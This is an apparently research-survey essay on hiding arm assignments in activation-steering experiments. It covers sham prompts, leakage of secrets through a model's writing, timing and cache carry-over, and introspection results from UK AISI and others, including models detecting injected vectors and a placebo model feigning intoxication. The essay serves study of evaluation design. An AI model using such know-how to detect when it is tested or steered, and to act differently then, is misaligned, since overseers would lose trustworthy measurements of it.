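The model abandoned 36% of tasks after the full relational message and 8% after the scrambled one, so the words alone weren't enough to make it stop. Santana and Vico conclude that the effect needs both the relational content and the first-person voice. The two comparisons behind this conclusion are significant after correction for multiple testing (*q* = 0.027 and 0.035), but they rest on 18 abandoned tasks out of 50 against 6 and 7, in one small model with one text per condition. Part of the result may simply reflect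 how clearly each message permits stopping. "You can stop if you want" is a much plainer permission than "The option to stop is available", and the technical messages never mention stopping.

The last column of the table matters more for designing a sham. When a model produces a token, attention weights set how much it draws on each earlier token, and the column shows how much the last 50 generated tokens drew on the message. Santana and Vico attribute the ordering to how surprising each text is. Among the four intelligible messages, however, the longer the message, the more attention it received. Attention over the whole context adds up to 1, so values this high must be totals for the message, and a longer message has more tokens to include in the total. Length can't explain the difference between the relational text (0.43) and its scrambled copy (0.55), because both contain the same 36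 words, and the scrambled text does seem to stand out more.

A sham can therefore contain exactly the same words as the real message and still be conspicuous. That did no visible harm here, since the abandonment rate was the same with the scrambled message as with no message. But in an experiment that asks the model whether anything unusual has happened, a paragraph of gibberish in one arm would ruin the comparison. Santana and Vico didn't ask the model which condition it was in, so their study measures how noticeable a sham text is but can't show whether an assignment leaked.

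A fluent sham prompt avoids gibberish but may itself be an intervention. *Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation* (2025) uses a control prompt meant to encourage introspection without offering any therapeutic tools. The version for simulated 18-year-olds begins by introducing "a new cognitive toolkit for introspection" and then asks for thoughts and feelings about each major event in as much detail as possible. This could easily change a simulated person's outlook, or at least lead them to say much more about it.

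Adding an arm with no message helps show whether the placebo text itself has an effect. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) included such an arm when it tested two models that judged cases with the help of written explanations. The models were right 47.9% of the time with real explanations, 45.8% with placebo explanations and 45.0% with none, and the differences were well within chance. If real and placebo explanations had raised accuracy equally, comparing only those two arms would have hidden the gain.

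### Messages written by a model that knows the arm

Some experiments use a second model to play the user or make up tool replies. If that model has access to the run's assignment (active or sham), its wording can reveal the assignment to the model being tested, even if its instructions are to keep the assignment secret.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested how well models keep such instructions. A writer model received a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and wrote a short story. A guesser, by default the same model, then read two stories with different secrets and picked the one that belonged to a given word. Guessing at random would be right half the time. There were five conditions:

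- The writer received the word without any request for secrecy.
- The writer had to avoid mentioning the word or hinting at it.
- The writer had to actively avoid themes, imagery and word choices associated with it.
- The writer had to keep the word secret and focus on a decoy word instead.
- The writer received no secret word.

No story contained its secret word, but the subject and imagery revealed it. One writer, whose secret word was "lighthouse", described an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The table gives the guesser's accuracy as a percentage. In the "any secret" test, the guesser had to pick which of two stories came from a writer with a secret word.

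| Writer and guesser | No hinting: which word | No hinting: any secret | Active avoidance: which word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 71.1 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 80.2 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 69.6 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 26.0 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 59.7 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 48.5 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 41.8 | 8.8 |

Under active avoidance, accuracy fell far below 50% for every model except DeepSeek, which means that the guesser reliably chose the wrong story. Writers had avoided the secret word so thoroughly that their stories resembled it less than an unrelated story did. When told to avoid "patience", for example, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds off in his car. Someone who knew this could reverse the guesses and be right about 91% of the time for GPT-5.4. Active avoidance did make the exact word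 harder to guess. When guessers had up to 20 attempts to name it without any options, they succeeded in 45 of 210 trials under the no-hinting instruction and in only 2 of 210 under active avoidance.

Each accuracy for "which word" comes from 420 trials, the number produced by pairing 15 stories in every possible way, in both orders and with either word as the target. If the trials were built this way, each story recurs dozens of times, and the significance tests overstate the certainty because they treat the trials as independent. The effect did reappear with two other sets of 15 words.

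The "any secret" test is closest to the problem of a hidden arm, because the reader has to tell whether a writer has a secret. The test is flawed, though, because the writers without a secret had a different prompt ("You are a creative writer"), which could have changed their style for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

In these experiments, a secret leaked through text, but the secret was a word like "violin", not an assignment to an experimental arm. The texts were also compared side by side, while a model under test usually sees only one conversation. I would still expect a simulated user who knows that the assistant has just become "calmer" to write differently from one who knows that nothing happened. Telling the simulated user to act natural is unlikely to prevent this, and telling it to hide the fact could make it seem oddly uninterested in the assistant's mood.

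It is safest if the writer doesn't know the arm, so the harness can withhold the assignment from it or have it write its messages before the assignment is drawn. If the writer must know, the form of the text affects how much leaks. Short jokes didn't leak at all, mostly because the models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was, and five-paragraph essays leaked clearly only for Llama 4. A one-word status reply has even less room for hints. Leakage increased when the secret was in the user message instead of the system prompt, reaching 93.6% for DeepSeek. The share of leakage that the decoy moved to the other word ranged from almost all for Llama 4 to none for Sonnet.

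A stronger model can also find information that a weaker one misses. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% for DeepSeek itself. A small model's failure to guess the arm is therefore limited evidence that a large one couldn't.

### The dispute over hiding the design

*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) argues that a model should know more about the experiment, rather than less, when it stands in for a person. A human participant's past and surroundings are fixed, but a model has only the prompt's description of a simulated participant and fills in the rest from whatever the prompt contains, including the treatment.

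Gui and Toubia use pricing as an example. A model told to play a customer looking at a product for $8 instead of $4 may infer that the shop is more expensive and that rival products also cost more. The experimenter meant to change only one price but has also changed the setting the model assumes. When Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o-mini to fill in details of the setting, its answers for the price last paid, the price of a competing product and the number of days to expiry all rose with the price in the prompt.

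For comparison with the model, about 1,000 Americans said whether they would buy each of 40 grocery products at random prices from zero to twice the normal price. Their purchases fell as prices rose, as expected. The model's purchases first rose and then fell, even with the free products left out.

Gui and Toubia trace this to an ambiguous prompt. If *D* is the price and *Y* the purchase, the experimenter wants P(*Y* | do(*D* = *d*)), the chance of a purchase when someone sets the price to *d*. But the prompt can equally mean P(*Y* | *D* = *d*), the chance of a purchase when the price happens to be *d*, and most prices in the training data are of this second kind. Gui and Toubia call the result confounding, although the invented details are mediators inside the simulation, like a mismatched tool reply.

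Specifying more details in the prompt, the natural remedy, can make simulated customers behave unrealistically. When the prompt fixed the price of a rival drink, they bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more, which real shoppers don't do. Gui and Toubia prefer to disclose the design in an unblinded prompt, which explains that the price is drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer sees only one price. Across a series of GPT models, this cut the average error in predicted purchase rates by anywhere from 1% to more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still very large. After fine-tuning on survey data, it was 0.134 with blinded prompts throughout and 0.113 with unblinded ones.

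The two prompts also differ in the role they give the model. The blinded prompt gives it the role of a customer, while the unblinded one gives it the role of an expert in predicting customers. Some of the improvement may come from this change in role. Keeping the role fixed and changing only the description of the design would show how much.

Later work supports the diagnosis more firmly than the cure. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, had simulated users read a leading statement or talk to an assistant that praised or criticised a book or film. They then asked questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the treatment, such as the user's race or political party, which epidemiologists call negative controls. To compare the answers, they used the total variation distance:

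TVD = ½ Σ |P(*z* | *A* = 1) − P(*z* | *A* = 0)|

The sum runs over the possible answers *z*. If there are two parties, and 60% of users in one arm say they belong to the first but only 45% in the other arm do, the distance is 0.15. Chance alone keeps the distance slightly above zero, but many of the models showed substantial differences, which means the simulated people changed along with the treatment.

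To fix this, Lin and colleagues gave each simulated user the same additional personal facts in both arms, rather than disclosing the design. They drew these facts from answers the simulated users had given in both arms. The drift shrank for many models, particularly when the facts were relevant to the question. It hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B, and in several models the first few generic facts, such as region and income, made it worse.

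*The PIMMUR Principles* takes the opposite view and requires that simulated participants stay unaware of the hypothesis and design. Given only the instructions from 576 studies, six recent models correctly identified the aim 65.2% of the time, so many models may know the design even when nobody discloses it. The researchers also re-ran a simulation of social balance, the theory that friendships and enmities settle into consistent patterns ("the enemy of my enemy is my friend"). The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% when they hid the theory and made the agents more realistic, and concealment seemed to account for most of the fall. But they hid the theory by no longer telling the agents who was friends with whom. The agents had to work this out from conversation, which makes balance harder to achieve whether or not they know the theory.

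Gui and Toubia want to forecast human behaviour accurately, and a full description of the survey improves the forecast. The audit, however, is meant to find out what the agents do without a script, and Bose's conformity result shows that at least one model readily follows a script once the prompt names it.

When both arms of a steering experiment use the same text, the model, which is the subject, cannot infer a different background from the wording. Gui and Toubia's problem returns when the visible messages differ, as they did in Santana and Vico's study. Experimenters can also disclose the design without disclosing the assignment, by stating in the prompt that half of all runs, chosen at random, involve real steering. If both arms contain that sentence, it is suggestion at worst. It may raise the number of false alarms, but it also replaces whatever the model would otherwise have inferred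 about the purpose of the questions. Running both arms with and without the sentence would show whether the measured effect depends on it.

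## What timing and order reveal

The active and sham arms can contain the same words but differ in the timing or order of events. Steering may slow a tool down, one conversation may hold several trials, or a safety monitor may interrupt some runs. Whether these differences reveal the arm depends on what reaches the model's context.

### What a model can know of time

A model can detect a delay between a tool call and its reply only if its context records the delay, for example through a timestamp, an elapsed-time field, a timeout error or a remaining budget. Without such a record, the context is the same in both arms even if the tool takes two seconds in the active arm and no time in the sham arm.

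Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models immediately after each task how long it had taken, with no timestamps in the context. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8. In longer tasks with tools, it reported that ten minutes of work had taken 30 seconds.

Agents that work with files and a command line have more evidence of elapsed time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent agents how long their finished runs of 23 tasks had taken. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when the record included time cues. Without them, the factor was 5.38 for Sol and about 2.6 for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. The records without time cues also lacked the models' encrypted reasoning, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

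Every log examined contained timing cues, including test reports ("Finished in 2.34s"), file dates and git histories. An agent with a command line can also read the clock before and after it calls a steering tool, so deleting the duration from the tool's reply may not hide how long the call took.

*Blindfold* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, reports that timing can reveal a hidden random assignment. None of these studies used a sham control, so they don't show how often timing has revealed whether steering was active or sham.

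### How time fields change behaviour

A time field can also distort a comparison without revealing the arm. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes. All the agents knew the total limit, but in one condition each message from the other side also began with the time left, such as "137 seconds left". The agents reached a deal in 97 of 300 negotiations with this addition and in 12 of 300 without it. The value of their offers hardly changed. When the limit was a number of turns instead, they reached a deal 98–100% of the time, so they were able to negotiate one.

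If a harness shows the remaining time and steering slows the model down, the model will see less time left in the active arm than in the sham arm. It may then hurry.

A time field can affect a model's behavior even when the model uses it poorly. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether 18 models would repeat a tool call when enough time had passed to make the earlier result stale. They scored agreement with human judgments on a scale where random guessing gives 50%. The best score was just above 55% without timestamps and below 65% with them. Most models called tools more often when they had timestamps, including when people thought a new call was unnecessary.

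Training can improve how models use timing cues. The model in *Timely Machine* (2026) learned to check its remaining budget with a timing tool and adjust its reasoning, so some models may get useful information from a cue that others misuse.

The simplest precaution is to leave time fields out of both arms and keep the experiment's clock where the model can't read it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran their timer outside the agent's container and used one hidden cutoff for all three versions of a task, which differed in how long the agent was told to work. Steering experiments also need a shared, hidden cutoff, and it should be generous, because a slower active arm would reach a tight cutoff more often. Running the sham through the same code at zero strength also helps even out the delays.

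### When steering starts and stops

A model can detect the order of tokens, though it may not be able to detect how many seconds pass. In this timeline, `#` marks steered tokens and `.` marks unsteered ones. The text is the same in every row up to the answer.

```
                     call   reply   filler   question   answer
Steered throughout    .       #       #         #         #
Stopped early         .       #       #         .         .
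Sham                  .       .       .         .         .
```

In the first row, the vector is still acting while the model answers. Suppose the model must choose between "calm" and "not calm", and *x* is the difference between the scores it gives them. The probability of "calm" is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

If *x*, the log-odds of answering "calm", is −1 without steering, the model gives that answer 27% of the time. If a "calm" vector adds 1.5 to *x*, the rate rises to 62%. This increase comes directly from the vector. The harness text hasn't leaked anything, and the model needn't have detected the steering.

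This is acceptable in a study of whether steering improves maths scores, where the experimenter wants to measure the effect on the answer. In a study of self-reports, it's a good reason to stop steering before the question. UK AISI did this in a test where the model had to identify an unnamed vector. The harness prefilled every assistant turn before the final answer, with the placeholder "{ }" where the model would otherwise have written under steering. Steering covered the user and assistant tokens between the calls to `take_drug` and `clear_effects`, and ended before a ten-option multiple-choice question. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* includes an experiment that injected a concept only over a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", so the injection also ended before the answer.

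Stopping steering before the answer removes its direct effect on the answer, but the KV cache still contains traces of the steered tokens. The switch can also be a cue, because the context contains both steered and unsteered passages and the model may be able to detect the contrast. Steering from the first token doesn't provide this contrast, so two active conditions with the same vector and strength could differ in how noticeable they are just because one starts later.

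Steering also has to start when the model is told it does. If the tool returns "calm applied" but the harness doesn't begin steering until the next turn, the model may find no change and conclude that it is in the sham arm. Random-vector controls should start and stop at the same tokens as the vector of interest.

### Learning to recognise steering from earlier trials

When several trials run in one conversation, the model can learn from the earlier ones. In 2026, researchers tested this with five open-weight models: Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo3.1-32B and Olmo3-7B. On each trial but the last, they steered the model with a concept's vector over the user's turn, then prefilled the assistant's turn with the correct label. On the last trial, they left the assistant's turn empty, and the model had to label a new injection. They didn't retrain the models, so any learning came from the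 examples in the context.

In one task, models had to identify the strength of the injection (low, medium or high), and in another, the layer where it happened (early, middle or late). The user's turn was a stock phrase, such as "The injection depth is", which gave no clue to the answer. With enough examples, all five models beat chance on the layer task. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B were nearly perfect on both tasks and could also classify strengths that hadn't appeared in the examples.

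Part of the improvement came from learning the answer format. The score was the probability a model assigned to the correct label, and with few examples most of the models spread their probability over openings such as "Please" or "Sure". Learning the format can't explain near-perfect scores, though, because a model that knew only the three labels would average about a third.

The injections were also strong. The researchers picked the strength at which each model did best on each task. On the layer task, that strength was 1.25 times the calibrated limit for coherent arithmetic in Gemma-4-31B and 1.75 times in Qwen3-32B. Gentler steering may be harder for models to recognise.

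In another task, the model had to add two numbers but double the result if it sensed a named emotion, such as anger. Some trials injected an unrelated concept instead, and others injected nothing. This is a useful test because an anger vector has no obvious way to push a sum towards its double. Only Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B learned to double the sum when the emotion was present. Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B almost never doubled it.

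The study used real interventions but didn't test blinding. The prompts mentioned hidden signals, the examples included the answers, and no task was simply to say whether steering was on. Still, the results show that some models can learn to recognise differences in steering within a single conversation. An experimenter who runs practice trials with answers, or writes "correct" after each guess, gives a model the same kind of information.

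Introspection research may intentionally give the model feedback on whether an intervention was active or sham, but the final accuracy then combines what the model could detect at the start with what it learned from the examples. Reporting the first trial separately, before any feedback, would help to distinguish the two. Experiments on other effects of steering have little reason to give this feedback at all.

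### Order and carry-over

A fixed order can reveal the arm without any labels. If active and sham trials alternate in one conversation, a model that detects steering once can work out the rest. Randomizing the order removes this pattern, but randomizing within small balanced blocks leaves the assignments partly predictable. With two active and two sham trials per block, a guesser who learns each assignment after the trial and always picks the arm that has come up less often in the block will be right 71% of the time on average. The last trial in each block is certain. Assigning every trial by a separate coin toss brings the guesser back to 50%, though the arms may end up unequal in size.

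Carry-over is harder to fix within a conversation. In the UK AISI test, both models identified vectors better than chance after the steering had stopped, as long as the harness kept the cache. A sham trial that follows an active one is therefore still partly active. Adding neutral turns between them doesn't remove the cached traces, and even if the harness rebuilds the cache, anything the model wrote under steering stays in the text. Starting every trial in a fresh context solves both problems and hides the order of earlier trials.

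The order of the conversations still matters, because the model or the service behind it can change. Sehgal and colleagues added new conditions several months after their main experiment and found that baseline rates varied between batches, so they compared conditions only within a batch. For one version of Qwen3-8B, the original provider no longer offered the checkpoint, and a replacement didn't reproduce the earlier baselines. If all the sham runs come two months after the active runs, a change in the service can look like an effect of steering. Balanced blocks, in which each batch contains both arms, help prevent this, and a model in a fresh context can't use the balance to guess its condition.

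The number of turns should also match between active and sham runs. Cheng and colleagues found that models called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps, and suggest that models may use the number of turns to estimate elapsed time. If steering lengthens the conversation before the final question, that extra length may account for part of the difference in the model's answers. Asking the question after a fixed number of turns prevents this.

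### Events that happen mainly in one arm

Some events are caused by the intervention's effects, so they can't be equally common in both arms. In early versions of the UK AISI experiment, the models often took such high doses of steering that they could no longer call the tool to clear it. The researchers added a "trip sitter", a monitor that cleared the steering the first time a model's output degraded and ended the run the second time.

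The post doesn't report whether the monitor sent the model a message when it stepped in, so we can't claim that its messages revealed the arm. In general, a notice such as "Output degraded, effects cleared" can identify the active arm, just as an error message that only active runs produce can. Even a silent monitor changes the comparison, because after it first steps in, an active run continues without steering and so becomes more like a sham run.

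Ending runs early can create a difference between the arms even if steering doesn't affect what models report. Suppose each arm has 100 runs, half with easy problems and half with hard ones, and models report feeling calm in 60% of easy runs and 20% of hard runs, with or without steering. The sham arm's rate is then 40%. In the active arm, steering degrades the output in 40 of the 50 hard runs, and the monitor ends them before the model can report anything. Of the 60 remaining runs, 32 end in a report of calm, which is 53%. The vector appears to have made the model calmer by 13 percentage points, but the difference is due to the loss of most of the hard runs.

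The experimenter can pair each active run with a sham run, as with failed tool calls, and interrupt both at the same turn with the same neutral message. The message shouldn't mention degraded output, because a model in the sham arm could reread its text and find nothing wrong. The pair stays matched in length if the experimenter analyses only what happened before the interruption. Alternatively, the experimenter can keep every run in the analysis and count an early stop as an outcome. The experimenter can also run a pilot to find a maximum dose at which the monitor rarely has to stop a run, although this limits what the experiment can show about stronger steering.

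## What the model's own earlier text reveals

An experimenter can match the prompts, tool replies and timing, but the model's own writing will still differ between the active and sham arms because steering changes it. If a "melancholic" vector makes the model's first reply gloomy, that reply stays in the context, and the model can draw on it for every later token. When a user asks whether anything affected the model, it can infer the answer from its gloomy reply, as anyone with the transcript could.

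### How the clues add up

Suppose that 40% of replies written under steering contain an odd remark, against 5% of replies written without it. Someone who reads one reply and guesses "active" only if it contains an odd remark will be right 67.5% of the time. Someone who reads five independent replies and guesses "active" if any contains an odd remark will be right about 85% of the time. So a long conversation can reveal whether steering was active even if each reply looks nearly normal.

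An intervention can act through the model's own earlier text without invalidating a study. A "focused" vector might raise maths scores by making the model write out more steps, and the benefit of having those steps in the context is then part of the vector's effect. In a study of self-reports, however, this indirect influence undermines the result, because a report based on the model's earlier text fails Lindsey's internality criterion.

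A sham arm doesn't remove the problem. Steering leaves traces in two places, the text and the KV cache, and an ordinary active run differs from a sham run in both. Separating them takes two further kinds of run:

| | Clean cache | Steered cache |
|---|---|---|
| **Text fixed in advance or written without steering** | Ordinary sham run | Prewritten text, processed under steering |
| **Text written under steering** | Steered text, given to an unsteered model | Ordinary active run |

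### Forty vectors and a placebo arm

The self-steering study by UK AISI shows how hard it is to separate the effects of the text from those of the steering when a model writes freely. Its 40 vectors covered emotions, cognitive states, real drugs, drugs from novels and films, invented drug names, and traits such as "honest". In the free-play part, both Qwen3 models could try any of the vectors and explore freely. The prompts presented the vectors as drugs, as cognitive aids or simply as vectors, and each version had its own placebo arm. Black and Bloom ran most of the experiments in two or three days at a hackathon, with code written largely by AI, and warn readers that the work is unpolished.

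In the published examples, Qwen3-32B feigns intoxication under placebo. Descriptions of strange sensations can therefore appear in both arms, which makes the text a less reliable guide to which arm the model is in. If a model in the sham arm has written about melting walls, that sentence is in its context when it describes its state again, and the model may add to the story.

Some steered text looks harder to fake. In one active run, Qwen3-8B overdosed and got stuck repeating itself until the safety monitor intervened. In another, it took "dissociated", "lsd" and several other vectors and adopted the persona of a synapse. A model in a sham run could invent the synapse persona, but it seems less likely to get stuck in a loop.

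Both models most often chose "creative", "focused" and "curious", but they differed in how often they picked negative states, such as "anxious" or "melancholic". Negative states' share of Qwen3-8B's picks was roughly three times as large in the active arm as in the placebo arm. The researchers tested this difference by shuffling the arm labels between whole runs, because picks within a run may have influenced each other. A difference that large came up less than once in 10,000 shuffles (*p* < 0.0001). For Qwen3-32B, the mix of picks was about the same in both arms (*p* = 0.40).

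Black and Bloom don't know why the smaller model did this. They suggest that it may have had a real preference, or may have been testing whether positive and negative vectors cancel out. In the active arm, the models went directly from "anhedonic" to "blissful" ten times, 3.76 times as often as expected by chance, which fits the second explanation. But that count combines the two models and has no placebo figure for comparison. A model could also pair those states by their names alone.

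The text a model wrote while steered may also explain its later picks. The first pick can't be affected because the model makes it before any steering. Qwen3-8B might have written a gloomy paragraph under "melancholic" and then chosen another dark state to match. It did return to "melancholic" more often than to several positive vectors. But the vector could also have directly made its own name more likely while the model was choosing, or a degraded model could have repeated its last call. The counts of picks can't distinguish between these explanations.

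Another part of the study shows that text alone can greatly change Qwen3-8B's choices. A simulated user rejected every answer to a maths problem for five rounds, whether or not it was right. Qwen3-8B used a vector at least once in about 10% of runs when the user was neutral or aggressive, and in about 70% when the user was sarcastic. Steering can't have caused this difference, because the model is unsteered when it first decides to use a vector. Its second most common choice under frustration was "dumbed_down", which it almost never chose in free play. Since a user's sarcasm can affect the model's choices this much, its own gloomy writing might too.

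The results on ordinary maths problems are similarly ambiguous. When the prompt required the models to use a tool to apply a steering vector to themselves, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by up to 42 percentage points, while Qwen3-32B's barely changed. The baseline was the same task without steering tools, so the drop combines the effects of the vector, the tool call and anything the model then wrote about being under the vector's influence.

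### Taking the model's writing out

Experimenters can remove the text as a clue by stopping the model from writing any. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues did this with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct in *Latent Introspection* (2026), and UK AISI later adapted their method.

The researchers wrote the whole first exchange in advance. The user's message described the experiment, and the model's turn contained only "{ }". In injected runs, they added a concept's vector to the middle third of the model's layers while the model processed this exchange, and stored the results in the KV cache. They then turned off the steering and added a question about whether the model detected an injected thought, followed by the start of the answer, "The answer is". They measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

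The visible text was therefore identical with and without an injection, and information about the injection could reach the answer only through the cache. The researchers also never let the model write a full answer, so it couldn't reason aloud about the clues. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues point out that this method can measure a tiny change in probability without thousands of sampled answers.

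The prompt sometimes included a document. One explained how a model can access its earlier internal states through the cache, and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper on introspection. Another was meaningless filler of the same length, and a third was a poetic text about salience and attention that was about as long. The filler controls for length, which matters because the steering covered the document too, so a longer document means more steered tokens. The table gives the average probability of "yes" over nine concepts when the prompt described the injection accurately. The figures for the filler and the poetic text come from vgel and colleagues.

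| Document | No injection | Injection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% | +0.1 points |
| Filler | 0.8% | 4.8% | +4.0 points |
| Explanation of introspection | 0.8% | 39.9% | +39.1 points |
| Poetic text | 46.9% | 30.2% | −16.7 points |

The explanatory document's length accounts for little of the increase seen with it. The document also hardly raised the false alarm rate. The poetic text raised that rate to close to half and made the model less likely to answer "yes" when there was an injection. The prompt was suggestive in every row, because it described half the trials as controls but then stated that a concept had been injected, which was false in the runs without an injection.

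Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used control questions to check whether an injection simply makes the model more willing to answer "yes" to anything. Answers to plain factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, shifted by less than 0.2 points, while answers to matters of opinion shifted by up to 8 points. Answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions they shifted more than answers to the question about injection. So an injection can also shift answers the model is unsure about. A vector of random noise with the same magnitude had almost no effect, which suggests that the content of the concept vectors matters.

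Stronger evidence comes from asking the model which concept the harness injected, with the answer given as a number from a shuffled list of nine. The researchers read the model's choice from an intermediate layer and measured how many bits of information it gave about the true concept. Perfect identification would give 3.17 bits. With the accurate description, the choice gave 0.61 bits without a document and 1.05 bits with the explanation. The best of the 24 combinations of description and document reached 1.66 bits. With that combination, the model recognised "programming" 99.9% of the time but never recognised "cats" or "bread".

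The information can be present even when the model answers "no". When the model was given the explanatory document and an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% at around the sixtieth of its 64 layers, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. A model's denial that it noticed anything therefore doesn't show that the assignment stayed hidden.

### Filler is not always neutral

The wording of the question changed the results more than the accuracy of the explanation did. The researchers scored each version by balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy with an injection and its accuracy without one, so guessing gives 50%. A vague version, which asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" at that moment, scored 68% without a document and 84% with the filler, the highest of all 24 combinations. Under the accurate description, the filler had only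 a minor effect.

Experimenters can't assume that meaningless text of the right length works as a placebo document. The text may add steered tokens or change how the model answers, and the size of the effect depends on the rest of the prompt.

The vague question also has a weakness, which Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge. If the injected concept of death still affects the cached tokens, "death" may well be salient, and the model can answer "yes" without recognising that anyone intervened. They claim only that the model's answers carry specific information about the injected concept. This distinction matters little to an experimenter who wants to hide the assignment, because information that reaches the answer can bias the comparison whether or not the model recognises where it came from.

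The explanatory document doesn't help every model. Qwen2.5-72B reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6% with the document under the accurate description. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy was 75.2% without a document and 37.9% with the explanatory one, which is worse than guessing. A prompt that exposes leakage in one model could therefore hide it in another.

### A vector called "d1"

UK AISI adapted the method to a tool that the model itself appears to call, in the test that stops steering before a ten-option question. The harness writes a call to `take_drug` for a vector labelled only `d1`, and uses the same "{ }" placeholder for the model's turn under steering. After steering stops, the model sees ten names with descriptions. Its score is the probability it gives to the correct letter, which would be 10% if it were guessing. The harness then clears the traces of steering from the KV cache and asks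 the same question about the same text.

The visible conversation is the same for every vector, since `d1` could stand for any of them. A model with a cleared cache should therefore do no better than chance. As expected, both models scored around 10%, which is evidence that the options didn't give the answer away. Clearing the cache also makes the run equivalent to a sham run with the same text.

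Qwen3-32B scored 14.3 points higher with the cache intact, and Qwen3-8B scored 8.2 points higher. Qwen3-32B's figure includes the effect of an explanatory text from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, which widened its gap by 4.5 points but widened Qwen3-8B's by only 1.6. Even at its best, Qwen3-32B gave the right option a probability of only about a quarter.

Individual vectors differed widely from these averages. Qwen3-8B gained about 14 points from the cache on positive states but only 5 on negative ones, while Qwen3-32B gained 18 and 12. For a few vectors, such as the invented drug "luciperidone", the cache didn't help or made the answer worse. An experiment could therefore stay blind with one vector but not with another at the same nominal dose. The researchers had used a small pilot to choose each vector's default dose, picking the one at which models identified the vector best before their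 output degraded, so vectors might be harder to identify at other doses.

The test measured leakage from a real intervention, but the task was to identify which vector the harness had applied, not whether it had applied one. A model might recognise "calm" among ten options and still be unable to tell a weak "calm" vector from a sham.

### When the model may write

In a second version of the test, the model could investigate `d1` freely, for example by taking the vector, writing a paragraph and taking more, before describing the effects in its own words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the description from 1 to 10 against the true description. For the comparison, the harness kept everything the model had written under steering, cleared the cache, and had the model submit its final description again.

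The model scored about the same whether its cache was kept or cleared. UK AISI think this is probably because the steered text was either informative to the model in both conditions or uninformative in both, so keeping the cache made no difference. If the text was informative, this is the simplest form of the self-reading problem, since the model with the cleared cache could get the answer only by reading the text.

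But the small gap doesn't by itself show that the prose revealed much. The scores in this version were weak throughout, and naming an effect without options is hard. vgel and colleagues couldn't get their model to name injected concepts without a list either, and found that it tended towards generic answers. The two comparisons to make are these:

- score with the steered cache − score with the cleared cache = what the cache adds to the text
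- score with the cleared cache − score under placebo = what the steered text reveals

UK AISI's design included placebo runs as a baseline for guessing. If the model scored well above that baseline after the cache was cleared, this would be direct evidence that it can tell its condition from its own earlier text.

An earlier self-steering experiment depended more heavily on what the model wrote. Sauers, Imago, Janus and Tessera described it in *Persistence and Introspection of Emotion Features* (April 2026), a report from the San Francisco research institute Anima Labs. They gave Kimi K2, a large open-weight model, a tool for steering itself with a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into more interpretable parts. Kimi could call the tool any number of times, and the steering took effect immediately. The prompt asked it to compare how it felt when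 steered with how it felt at baseline and to give one score from 0 to 100.

The baseline was the control, and the protocol, as a reader quotes it in a comment on UK AISI's post, mentions no placebo version of the tool. Kimi knew when it had called the tool, so it wasn't blind to whether it was in the baseline or steered state, and it could also compare what it had written in each. The prompt told it to "disregard surface-level emotional subject matter or topic", but that instruction may not have been enough. In Szeider's study, two models' ratings fell after a fake reset even though the prompt had told them to ignore its wording. Even with a sham version of the tool, Kimi could still have used the text it wrote under real steering as a clue.

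### Giving the steered text to an unsteered model

A steered model sometimes breaks off mid-answer, writes something like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and starts again. It may have detected the steering, or it may only be reacting to mistakes in the text it has already written. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that text alone could explain the behaviour.

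In one experiment, five models answered everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, while every generated token was steered towards an unrelated topic. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while a vector steered it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a much better explanation, though with a stray reference to an optical law. It restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved in 3.8%. The smaller models restarted in at most 1.2%.

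Without steering, the models didn't restart once in 7,892 trials. But the unsteered answers stayed on topic and scored about 91 out of 100, so there was nothing to correct. Because the sham arm lacked both the vector and the off-topic text, the fact that restarts occurred only in the active arm doesn't show that the models detect the vector.

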